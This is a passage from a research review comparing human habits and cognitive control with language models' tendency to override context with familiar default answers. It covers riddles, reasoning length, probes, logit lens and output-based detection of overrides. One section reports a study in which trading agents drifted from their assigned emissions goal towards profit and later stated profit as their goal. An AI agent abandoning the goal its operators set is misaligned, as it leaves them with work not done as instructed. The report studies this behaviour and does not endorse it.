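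These amounts of practice are tiny compared with years of driving to the same office, so the failures don't show that people lack habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had trained more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. This is hard to explain if repetition alone creates habits.

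A positive result can also mislead. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that researchers may mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if the outcome still has some value. For example, someone who would happily eat one more crisp has a reason to press the key. A person may also keep pressing because their goal-directed control is weak, even if their habits are no stronger than anyone else's. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control better explains why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for worthless outcomes.

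### What the test would be for a model

An altered riddle is not a devaluation test, because it changes which answer is correct rather than removing the value of an outcome. A proper test needs an agent (a model that takes actions and receives their results) that has learned which action produces which outcome.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose such a test in order to compare the two explanations of compulsive behaviour. They would train a language-model agent with rewards to give particular responses to particular cues. One copy would receive brief training and an identical copy much longer training. The researchers would then set one reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome had become worthless, and test it without feedback. If the agent kept responding, the explanations would predict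 different results:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent keep responding? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Well |
| What happens if researchers switch off the link from cue to response? | It keeps responding | It stops |

Unlike rats, language models have learned from text about habits. A model whose prompt describes thousands of rewarded responses might therefore persist simply because such stories usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber would check for this by giving an untrained copy the training history in words. If that copy behaved the same way, the result would not show that training had created a habit. They put most weight on the last row of the table, switching off a pathway, because it changes the model but not its input. That test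 works only if researchers can find separate components for habitual and goal-directed control, and a language model may not have them.

Schulz and Scheuber have not run a devaluation experiment on a language model, and they mention none by anyone else. They reviewed 43 studies of psychiatric and related states in machines, so they could have missed one in research on habits. For now, the claim that language models have habits in the psychologists' sense rests on analogy.

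### Agents that repeat their own actions

The nearest evidence comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*), who studied whether agents drift from their goals while managing a simulated share portfolio. The agents' overall goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies they invested in, but they were instructed to make money until the fund reached a certain size. They were then supposed to return to the original goal by buying shares in cleaner companies and selling polluting ones.

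Arike and colleagues compared each agent with a baseline agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the baseline agent spent 80 percent of its budget on cleaner companies and the tested agent spent 60 percent, the drift score was 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A separate score measured the failure to sell polluting shares.

All four models drifted more after a longer money-making phase, which resembles the effect of extensive training on rats. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent its budget as well as the baseline agent in all 240 runs, and after 64 rounds it fell only slightly short in selling old shares. In general, the agents were worse at selling the wrong shares than at not buying more of them.

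The drift might have occurred because the original instruction was by then tens of thousands of tokens back. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the messages to the agents but replaced the agents' past replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

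Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Models that drifted more in the original experiment also tended to copy the nonsense more, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The score is also a poor measure here, because an agent that writes nonsense can't place any trades and receives a high drift score without pursuing profit.

The agents' stated goals further complicate the comparison with habit. In the version where messages from colleagues also pushed for profit, Arike et al. asked each agent at the end what its goal was. The models that drifted most often gave a goal that included profit or was only profit. A person acting from habit does something that no longer serves their goal, whereas these agents may have been consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The models also date from 2024, and even then the best of them drifted little.

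### A habit that slower responses conceal

Habits may be hard to produce in the laboratory because people have time to stop themselves. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, trained 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 trials over four days, the researchers swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, compared with about 40 when they had hardly practised the old one, so the four days of practice seemed to have made no difference.

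The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1,200 ms before that tone. With less than about 300 ms, people could only guess. With 300 to 600 ms, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. Over the first 300 ms in which accurate responses were possible, these errors were 25 percentage points more common than after minimal practice. Over the next 300 ms, the difference was 7 points.

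Hardwick and colleagues explain the result with two processes that run at the same time. The old response becomes ready at time $T_{\text{old}}$ and the new one, usually later, at time $T_{\text{new}}$, when it replaces the old one. Someone who has to respond at time $t$ makes the habitual error if only the old response is ready:

$$P(\text{old response at } t) = P(T_{\text{old}} < t) \times P(T_{\text{new}} > t)$$

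Suppose, using invented numbers, that at 450 ms the old response is ready on 80 percent of trials and the new one on 30 percent. The chance of a habitual error is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. By 900 ms the old response is always ready and the new one is ready on 95 percent of trials, so the chance falls to 0.05. The habit is as strong as before, but the person rarely shows it. In another experiment, more practice made the old response ready sooner, which gave it more time to appear.

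But time pressure doesn't expose every habit. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training and the same range of preparation times. One group had to switch to a new response for some cues, as in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment. The other learned that one outcome was now worthless and had to stop responding to the cues for that outcome.

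In the group that switched, habitual errors fell by 28 percentage points between the shortest preparation times and the longest. In the devaluation group, responses for the worthless outcome rose by about 4 to 7 points with more time, largely because of two people who seemed to have reversed the instructions. People with little time also often failed to respond, whatever the cue, and not responding was correct for the worthless outcome. After an adjustment for these missed responses, extra time reduced habitual responding, but far less than in the group that switched.

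Some of the people who kept responding may also have forgotten what each cue led to. Scores on a test of this knowledge fell from 93 to 79 percent over the training. The same ambiguity arises when a model recommends walking to the car wash, since it too may simply lack the fact that should have changed its response.

Altered puzzles are more like the switching task than devaluation, because the model has to replace one answer with another. So Hardwick and colleagues' results are the better guide to how more thinking might affect a model's answers, if thinking affects models the way extra time affects people.

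### Fast and slow responses in conflict tasks

In conflict tasks, too, the prepotent response is clearest when people respond early. On incongruent flanker and Simon items, errors are concentrated among the fastest responses, which can be wrong more often than right, while slower responses are mostly correct.

Researchers can also look at how interference in correct responses changes with speed. They sort the response times for congruent and incongruent items separately, from fastest to slowest, and divide each list into equal groups. They then subtract the congruent time from the incongruent time in each matching pair of groups. In the standard Simon task, the difference usually shrinks among slower responses and sometimes reverses, while in the Stroop task it usually grows.

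A common explanation is that the position of a stimulus activates a response quickly, and that this activation then fades or the person suppresses it. A word's influence lasts longer, so it still affects slow responses. If this is right, waiting removes one kind of prepotent response better than another. But responding slowly is different from being given extra time, because people choose when to respond. Some Stroop responses may be slow because the conflict on that trial was unusually strong, or because attention lapsed and the word influenced the response.

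People who choose when to respond in a conflict task can delay until they have overcome the prepotent response. Forcing them to respond at a set moment prevents this delay. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) used this method and found that the prospect of a reward made the goal-directed response ready sooner.

Researchers who study thinking in models face the same choice. Models tend to write more on difficult items, so comparing long answers with short ones would confuse the effect of thinking with the effect of difficulty. It is better to set the amount of thinking and compare answers to the same items at different amounts.

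### Thinking about "some" and "or"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two common words, "some" and "or". Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is literally true if they all play. Likewise, "or" often suggests "not both". Kou and colleagues changed only how much each model thought, and asked it what the speaker believed.

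Of 40 open models, 30 gave more literal answers to "some", "or" or both when they thought. In Qwen3-32B, the share of "not all" answers fell by 51 percentage points. GPT-5's answers also became more literal between its lowest and highest settings, by 21 points for "some" and 19 for "or". But thinking made DeepSeek-V4-Pro 9 points more likely to choose "not all". Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 21 points more likely to choose it in a yes-or-no format but 5 points less likely with three options.

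To see when the interpretation changed, Kou and colleagues cut off the models' thinking at various points and made them answer immediately, a method close to forcing a response in people. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36 percent of the time with no thinking, 52 percent after 128 tokens, and 1 percent after it had finished thinking. In about two thirds of cases, at least one early cut produced "not all" although the final answer was literal. As in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, forcing early answers revealed a tendency that didn't show in the final ones.

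Describing this as cancelling a default fits some models better than others. Qwen3-8B was already more likely to give the literal reading before it started thinking, so thinking mostly strengthened that tendency. The description fits Qwen3-32B better, because its share of "not all" answers fell by 57 points during thinking and so must have started above half.

It also isn't the correction of an error, because both readings are acceptable. If a colleague writes that some of the tests failed, they probably mean that others passed. An assistant that insists all of them may have failed is logically right but misses this likely meaning. Thinking doesn't make models more literal about everything, however. It helped most of the larger Qwen3 models with figurative language, and it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

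Extra thinking leads many models away from reading "some" as "not all", but extra time seems to lead people towards that reading. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which adults judged sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". Those who rejected the sentence, because all elephants are mammals, took longer than those who accepted it, and people rejected it less often under time pressure. Other researchers dispute the general conclusion that the "not all" reading takes extra effort, and the contrast with models depends on that conclusion.

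Training can also change the answer that a model gives without thinking. A basic version of OLMo-3 favoured "not all" on 76 percent of items. After training on examples of written reasoning, it did so on 40 percent, still without thinking first. A habit of strict logical checking can apparently affect the immediate answer as well.

### Thinking that returns to the usual solution

Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, but the results for other models were mixed. With thinking, accuracy fell from 73 to 53 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 65 to 38 percent for the larger Qwen3-235B, but stayed at 66 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 38 percent, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary model it is based on.

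Jang and colleagues also limited how much Qwen3-32B could think about competition problems. When it reached the limit, they added a sentence saying that time was short, then made it answer.

| Thinking allowed | Right on altered problems | Right on original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No limit | 30% | 73% |

Extra thinking helped the model on the original problems but hurt it on the altered ones. The altered problems may need fewer steps, which would explain why 2,000 tokens were enough, but not why more tokens led to more mistakes. The margins of error are about 6 to 8 points, so the difference between the top and bottom rows is convincing, but some of the smaller differences between rows are not. With thinking turned off, the model got 43 percent of the altered problems right, so it was not just guessing,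 unlike a person with less than 300 ms, who can only guess.

To trace how the familiar solution entered a model's reasoning, Jang and colleagues used software to score how similar each paragraph was in meaning to a solution to the original problem and to a solution to the altered one. Accuracy changed little until about 40 percent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. When a reasoning model ended with a wrong answer, its later paragraphs resembled the original solution more than its earlier ones did. The measure is crude, since solutions to similar problems share much of their wording. Still, it suggests that in these cases the models moved towards the familiar solution as they reasoned, whereas Hardwick and colleagues' participants moved away from the familiar response.

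### When thinking corrects a default

A model's thinking differs from a person's extra time to respond partly because the model's thinking leaves a written record. A person who briefly prepares the wrong key press can replace it without leaving such a record. If a model mistakenly writes "this is the Tower of Hanoi", it can still correct itself, but the mistake remains in the text that every later step builds on.

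The bigger difference is the kind of default involved. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, the default was a single key press that was ready before the better response. In an altered maths problem, the default may be a whole method, and the model can use its thinking to carry that method out. Luchins's water jar experiment is the closer human comparison. His participants had time to look for the short solution, but many spent it applying the long one they had practised.

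This suggests that thinking corrects a default when the model's usual method for a problem brings up the fact that rules the default out. If the usual method is itself the default, thinking elaborates it. In a written flanker task, a model that lists the letters in order can identify the middle one before it answers, which may be why thinking helped so much in de Langis and colleagues' tests. Thinking is harmful in the altered competition problems because the model has learned to start by recognising the problem and setting up the standard solution. With "some" and "or", the usual method is to check what strictly follows, and whether that improves the answer depends on what the speaker meant.

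The explanation fits these results after the fact, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash was unaffected on the altered puzzles, or why prompts to think step by step barely changed selectivity on Li and colleagues' constraint questions. The riddle results of Fascendini and colleagues don't help test the explanation, since their models answered without thinking.

A better test would apply Kou and colleagues' method to altered puzzles. Researchers could cut the thinking off at several points, require an answer each time, and record whether it was right, the familiar wrong answer or something else. They would need to repeat this with versions reworded so that they don't resemble a famous puzzle. If the familiar answer became more common with more thinking on the altered puzzles, while accuracy rose on the reworded ones, the familiar method would be the likely cause. If accuracy fell on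 both, the harm from long thinking would have a more general cause, such as second-guessing an easy answer.

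## How an override can be detected

Cutting off a model's thinking can show when the familiar answer takes over, but only to someone who already knows the right answer. A user who doesn't know it needs some other sign of an override. In people, lower confidence seems to be such a sign, since those who give an intuitive wrong answer are often a little less sure of it than usual. A similar sign in a model might appear in its activations, its probabilities or what it writes.

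### Doubt in people who answer wrongly

In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 students problems like this one. A sample contains 995 women and 5 men. Jo, who was drawn at random from the sample, is 23, is finishing an engineering degree and likes to go out with friends, play loud music and drink beer. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? The description suggests a man, but women outnumber men 199 to 1, so "man" is the better answer only if the description fits men more than 199 times as often as it fits women.

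A control version switched the numbers, so the description and the sample both pointed to a man. Each student solved three conflict problems and three control problems and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Half the students saw a given description in a conflict problem, and the other half saw it in a control problem.

The students got only 20 percent of the conflict problems right, compared with 95 percent of the control problems. They were about 10 points less confident on the conflict problems, and the drop was as large when De Neys and colleagues counted only the wrong answers. It also appeared on the first problem in the booklet, before the students could have worked out what the experiment was about. A second experiment found a similar drop on a different kind of problem. Among adolescents, the drop was about 10 points at age 16 but 4 at age 13, which fits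 other evidence that conflict monitoring develops late.

Other measures also suggest that people detect the conflict. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* found that people who gave the intuitive answer were slower and less confident. In an earlier brain-scanning study by De Neys, the anterior cingulate cortex was more active on conflict problems whether or not the person got them right. Yet when people thought aloud, those who answered wrongly hardly ever mentioned the sizes of the two groups. De Neys and colleagues conclude that people register the conflict without being able to explain it, and then fail to suppress the intuitive answer. If so, many of these errors are overrides. But they accept that people may instead weigh the group sizes against the description and find the description more convincing.

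### Later doubts about the human evidence

People can be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones and still be very confident. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) used trick problems such as the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In two studies, people were about as confident in their wrong answers to such problems as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. They were even more confident when they got the trick problems right, so their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. But an observer who trusted every answer above a fixed level of confidence would have accepted many of the errors.

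It is also unclear what people are detecting. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, tested arguments such as one that concludes that an animal has a beak because it is a bird and any animal with a beak is a bird. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. If people sense logical errors, they should be less confident about this argument than about an invalid one with a false conclusion, where logic and belief agree. They were more confident, with average ratings of 72 when the conclusion was true and 66 when it was false. Valid arguments showed the usual pattern, with 69 when logic and belief conflicted and 76 when they agreed.

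A likely reason is that these invalid arguments feel valid. With seven seconds to judge arguments made of nonsense words, people accepted 66 percent of the invalid ones and 73 percent of the valid ones. An unbelievable conclusion then conflicts with the feeling that the argument is valid, and both the feeling and the belief are intuitions. On this account, a drop in confidence shows that two responses compete, but not that the person has access to the right one.

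The signal also varies from task to task. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) found that fewer people detected conflict as the problems became more complex, and that people who detected it in one task often missed it in another. Even where the effect is reliable, an average difference of 10 points between two sets of problems can't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

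### Reading the middle layers

Researchers can look for the right answer inside a model even when it gives the wrong one. The simplest method is the *logit lens*. It puts the activations from an earlier layer through the output layer, the step that normally produces the final token scores, as if the model had stopped there. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$ at the end of the prompt, the scores are

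$$z_\ell = W \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual final rescaling and $W$ contains the weights of the output layer. The usual formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied this to 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Their prompts contained a false statement and a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". At each layer they computed

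$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{London}) - \log P_\ell(\text{Warsaw})$$

and averaged it over 500 prompts. In every family of models, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

An override might be detectable when the answer from the context leads in the middle layers and the familiar answer overtakes it later. Averages can't show whether this happens on individual prompts. If neither answer leads in the early layers, the model may still have the information in a form that the output layer can't read.

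Using a different method, Rana (2026) also found in *The Shape of Wisdom* that answers emerge around the middle of the network or later. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as "Argentina". For each answer, Rana averaged the activations from the training questions that received it, then checked which average each new question's activations were closest to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest average matched the model's answer for 32 percent of questions at layer 14 and 71 percent at layer 15. The other models showed a similar jump, between 47 and 71 percent of the way through the network. Late in the network, the method worked just as well after Rana removed the parts of the activations that the output layer uses to write the answers' names. This suggests that activations contain information about an answer that the logit lens misses.

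The wording of the question also strongly affected the results in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital on none of the prompts in the question-and-answer format, but on 95 percent of them when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells before the question raised the share of answers from the context from 29 to 93 percent in one model, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in another. A detector tuned on one wording could therefore fail on another.

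Not all the memorised answers are overrides, because it is debatable whether a false statement about Poland calls for the answer "London". The phrase "Of course" could easily be read as asking for the real capital. Some of the smaller models also had no default to override. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who wrote various books, without any false statement, these models never named the right author.

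### Training a probe to find conflict

A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because it learns how the activations encode that information. To build one, researchers record a model's activations on labelled prompts, train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those activations, and test it on new prompts. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether the evidence in a prompt was conflicting or consistent. They assembled 5,781 examples of six kinds of conflict. The first three kinds in the table have a right answer, while the other three call for a balanced summary.

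| Kind of conflict | What disagrees | GPT-5, right answers | Llama-3.1-8B, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some of the evidence is false | 61.5% | 27.5% |
| Inferential | Different lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| Temporal | Statements were true at different times | 68.0% | 19.5% |
| Granularity | Compatible answers differ in how specific they are | – | – |
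| Perspective | Sources hold opposing views | – | – |
| Ambiguity | Different people or things share a name | – | – |

For most of the six kinds, the probes scored above 0.85 in the middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a probe rates a random conflicting prompt above a random consistent one, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar trends.

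A model could fail to resolve a conflict even when the conflict was detectable in its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, temporal conflicts were among the first to become readable, yet the model answered fewer than one in five of those questions correctly. Yang and colleagues report detection and accuracy separately, so their results don't show whether a model is more likely to be right on the items where the conflict is clearest in its activations.

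These are also conflicts between pieces of evidence in the prompt, rather than between the prompt and an answer learned in training. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a preference for whichever evidence comes first. A probe trained on such cases might not detect the conflict in an altered riddle, whose text is consistent.

The high scores may also partly reflect how Yang and colleagues made the consistent prompts, which was mostly by removing evidence. For temporal conflicts, for example, they kept only the evidence that fitted a single date. A probe could therefore do well by detecting several dates or a longer prompt. Replacing the conflicting evidence with agreeing evidence of the same length would be a fairer test.

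### Information that is present but unused

Suppose a story moves the capital of France to Lyon, the model answers "Paris", and a probe reads "Lyon" from its activations. This could be an override, but there are two other possible explanations. The probe may only be detecting that the word "Lyon" appeared in the prompt, or the model may have worked out that Lyon is the capital without ever using that information to choose its answer.

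*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) demonstrates both problems with prompts that differ in a single token. One experiment tested whether a digit from a maths question was still present in the activations at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe identified the digit only 12 to 27 percent of the time in four models, when guessing would give 10 percent. Shalev Merin then compared ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted what their activations had in common. This raised accuracy to 79 to 88 percent on average in three of the models and at least 92 percent in the other. The digit was present even when the ordinary probe failed to identify it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model missed something in its prompt.

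A successful probe isn't conclusive either, because every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt. One model held a readable trace of a colour word from an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to read a conclusion may therefore be reading the words that the conclusion depends on.

The clearest case of unused information came from prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". For a French city, the model has to identify France before it can answer "Paris", although it never writes "France". In Qwen2.5-7B, Shalev Merin could read the country from the last token at least 92 percent of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing all the activations at that token with those for a city in another country had no effect on the answer up to layer 20. At the city's own token, replacing only the part that encoded the country changed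 the answer to the other country's capital in 79 percent of pairs. This suggests that the model used the country information at the city's token rather than at the last token, where a researcher would naturally look for it.

The controls in these arithmetic and recall experiments would also work for overrides. For example, France could move its capital from Paris to Lyon in one story and from Lyon to Paris in another. Both stories contain the same words, so a probe that tells them apart must detect more than the presence of "Lyon".

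### Changing the activations

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the answer changes. Wang's patching of redefined words is one example. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Observation to Intervention* that such experiments are much easier to control in language models than in human brains.

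However, correcting a model's answer by intervening on its activations doesn't necessarily show that the model knew the right answer, because a late intervention can supply the answer itself. Rana took questions that models had answered wrongly and shifted the models' activations from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Late in the network, this corrected 83 to 97 percent of the answers, while random shifts of the same size corrected only 2 to 4 percent. But shifting the activations towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer 82 to 95 percent of the time.

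A better test for an override would change only what the model took from the context. Researchers could take a run where the story moves the capital to Lyon but the model answers "Paris", and replace the activations that encode the move with those from the story that keeps the capital in Paris. If the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" grew, the encoded move had been favouring "Lyon", but too weakly to change the answer. If the lead stayed the same, the model might not have used the move, or the researchers might have replaced activations in the wrong place, as they would have done at the last token in Shalev Merin's experiment. They would need to show that the same replacement changes the answer in runs where the model correctly answers "Lyon".

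### Signals without access to activations

Most users of commercial models can't see the activations, so they have to rely on the output. Each signal available there misses certain kinds of override.

| Signal | What it needs | What it misses | Example of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second-best answer | Access to probabilities | A default with nearly all the probability | A right answer that narrowly beats the default |
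| Disagreement across samples | Several runs of the same prompt | A default that wins every time | A question with several good answers |
| Stated confidence | A request for a rating | A default given with high confidence | A cautious rating of a right answer |
| Matched prompt with the critical fact changed | Knowing which fact matters, and a second run | A wrong answer that happens to change too | A fact that shouldn't have changed the answer |

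On average, the probability of a model's chosen answer helps to detect errors. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found that the chosen answer had an average probability of 0.55 when it was right and 0.25 when it was wrong. Many of those errors probably came from hard questions on which no answer stood out, whereas in an override one answer has a much higher probability than the others. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models gave some wrong answers with high certainty even though they could answer the same questions correctly.

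The rank of an answer the model didn't give can be more informative than its confidence in the answer it gave. Rana looked at wrong answers to open questions and tried to identify the cases in which the model could still choose the right answer from a list. The right answer's rank in the output identified these cases with scores of 0.77 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence in its own reply. This method requires knowing the right answer, but that is less of an obstacle when the context names the alternative, because a user who suspects that "Lyon" matters can look up its probability directly.

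Errors are harder to detect when the model lacks information it needs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked models about texts with special terms but left out the definitions they needed. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, signals based on confidence and repeated answers separated wrong answers from right ones with scores of only about 0.62. These errors weren't overrides, because the models had no definition to override. They resemble a failure to infer that the car has to be at the car wash, and a user couldn't rely on signs of uncertainty to reveal that failure either.

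Repeated sampling can't detect an override when the model gives the default answer every time. Most of the models in Wunderlich's car-wash test never chose driving, so repeating the question would not have revealed any disagreement among each model's answers. Using larger models may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors that a model repeated every time stayed as common or became more common.

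*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that comparing different models catches some of these repeated errors. This comparison should help less with overrides, because models trained on similar text often share the same defaults. For example, most models gave the same answer to the car wash question, which was to walk.

The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones, a difference too small to separate the two reliably (a score of 0.56). *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a much better score of 0.88 when a model rated its confidence in medical decisions. But the model's confidence responded properly only to missing information, not to conflicting evidence.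 This is a serious weakness for detecting overrides, which involve such conflict. Hou and colleagues found that the probabilities behind an answer are more informative than the stated rating, which is another reason to prefer probabilities where they are available.

Reading a model's thinking can reveal conflicts that its reply leaves out. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. For Gemini and two open models, the contradiction appeared much more often in their thinking than in their explanations to the user. Finding a conflict doesn't settle which answer the model should give, though. Models that mentioned the conflict to the user were more likely to keep their memorised answer, which is sensible if the document is wrong but would be an override if the document were a story about a fictional France.

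The matched prompt tests whether the answer depends on the fact that should decide it, which the other three signals do not test. This applies the idea behind selectivity to a single question. If a model gives the same answer with and without the fact, either it ignored the fact or its default answer outweighed the fact. A separate question about the fact can help distinguish these cases.

Rewording the prompt while keeping the same fact can also help detect an override. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts errors by whether any of a fixed set of alternative prompts produces the right answer. If one does, the model was able to answer correctly. It may have been able to even if none does, since a prompt outside the set might have worked.

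### A confident override that looks like a normal answer

A conflict measure based on a model's output can miss an override, as this invented example shows. Two models read stories about France and name its capital in the story. The measure here is the product of the two highest probabilities, as in the simplest version of Botvinick and colleagues' formula.

| Model and story | Most probable answer | Runner-up | Conflict |
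|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, capital moves to Lyon | Lyon, 0.60 | Paris, 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Model B, capital moves to Lyon | Paris, 0.97 | Lyon, 0.01 | 0.0097 |
| Model B, capital stays in Paris and a character visits Lyon | Paris, 0.98 | Versailles, 0.01 | 0.0098 |

A conflict threshold of 0.05 would flag Model A's right answer and miss Model B's wrong one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because Model B's conflict is slightly higher when it answers correctly. Sampling is little better, because there is about a 54 percent chance (0.97^20) that 20 samples from Model B would all be "Paris".

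Suppose Model B gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001 in the story where the capital stays in Paris and 0.01 in the story where it moves to Lyon. The increase is only 0.009, so the fact that should decide the answer barely affects it. But "Lyon" has become ten times as probable, which is a substantial change on a logarithmic scale. Both stories mention Lyon, so the word's presence alone doesn't explain the increase. This suggests that the model processed the move but that its default was much stronger. If the model also correctly states, in a separate prompt, that the story moves the capital, an override becomes the most likely explanation.

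The comparison works only because someone knew which fact to change. In the car-wash question, a user who realised that the answer depends on where the car is would already know to drive. Matched prompts are therefore more useful for testing a model in advance than for catching a mistake in an ordinary conversation. A second model could suggest facts to change, but it might also overlook the critical one.

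## How an override can be corrected

Once a matched prompt has shown that a model falls back on the familiar answer to some kind of question, its developers can try to prevent the error in advance or correct it while the model is answering. *The variable nature of cognitive control* (Braver, 2012) makes a similar distinction in people between *proactive control*, in which a person keeps the goal active before any conflict begins, and *reactive control*, in which the conflict brings the goal back. In a Stroop task, a person using proactive control keeps the instruction to name the ink color in mind between items, while a person using reactive control lets it lapse until a conflicting word appears.

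People seem to switch between preparing for conflict in advance and responding once it occurs. In a memory task, Burgess and Braver found that when misleading test items were common, activity in the prefrontal cortex rose before every test item. When they were rare, it rose only after a misleading item had appeared.

Each kind of control has a drawback. Keeping a goal active takes up working memory and makes people less responsive to the unexpected. Reactive control leaves working memory free but needs a cue to trigger it. In Braver's example, someone who plans to buy groceries after work and relies on a reminder will drive straight home if they don't notice the shopping list on the car seat.

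In language models, the first drawback applies to reactive remedies instead. Many of them need extra computation for every token, while training changes the weights once and adds no computation when the model answers. The other drawbacks still apply. A trained tendency may also operate where it does harm, and a remedy triggered by signs of conflict will miss a confident override.

### What works against human habits

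An *if-then plan* is a decision to do a particular thing when a particular cue appears. It combines both kinds of control, because the person makes the plan beforehand but the cue triggers it. Cohen, Bayer and colleagues (2008) tested such plans with the version of the Simon task that uses tones. Thirty-six people were on average 44 ms slower when the tone came from the side opposite the correct key (406 ms) than when it came from the same side (362 ms). Each person then made a plan for one conflicting tone, such as pressing the right key especially fast on hearing the low tone from the left.

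The Simon effect disappeared for the tone in the plan, but a 22 ms effect remained for the other tone. The plan always came in the second half of the experiment, so practice may explain the drop from 44 to 22 ms, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two tones. However, errors on items without conflict rose from about 2 to 5 percent.

Vaguer plans may help less. *The puzzle of profitless pre-cues* describes a Stroop experiment in which people planned to focus hard on naming the ink color whenever they got a signal that the next list would contain mostly congruent words. Their control improved somewhat, but only on the first word of the list.

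The benefit for everyday goals is uncertain. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, cite an analysis of 94 studies in which if-then plans improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. For healthy eating, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists three analyses with effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and the last fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias. (These three also included other kinds of planning.)

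Changing the cue can also interrupt a habit. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) found in *The Pull of the Past* that habitual popcorn eaters ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, but only in a cinema. The tests of unpuzzles showed that rewording a familiar puzzle can similarly keep a model from giving its default answer. This correction is of limited use, because a user who knows which wording to remove has usually already noticed that the default answer is wrong.

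People overcome some habits only when they have a stronger incentive. For example, people find it easier to withhold a key press at a red light than at a green one. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi, 2020) found that feedback on performance didn't remove this difference, but feedback combined with money did.

If-then plans can also make people less flexible. In *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* (van Timmeren and de Wit, 2022), people learned which ice-cream van delivered which ice cream. Some rehearsed plans about the vans ("if I see this van, I will press"), and others rehearsed goals about the ice creams. The plans helped during training but made performance worse in a later test, whether or not the value of the ice cream had changed. Van Timmeren and de Wit suggest that people who linked the van directly to the key press learned less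 about what each van delivered.

### Training on examples where the familiar answer is wrong

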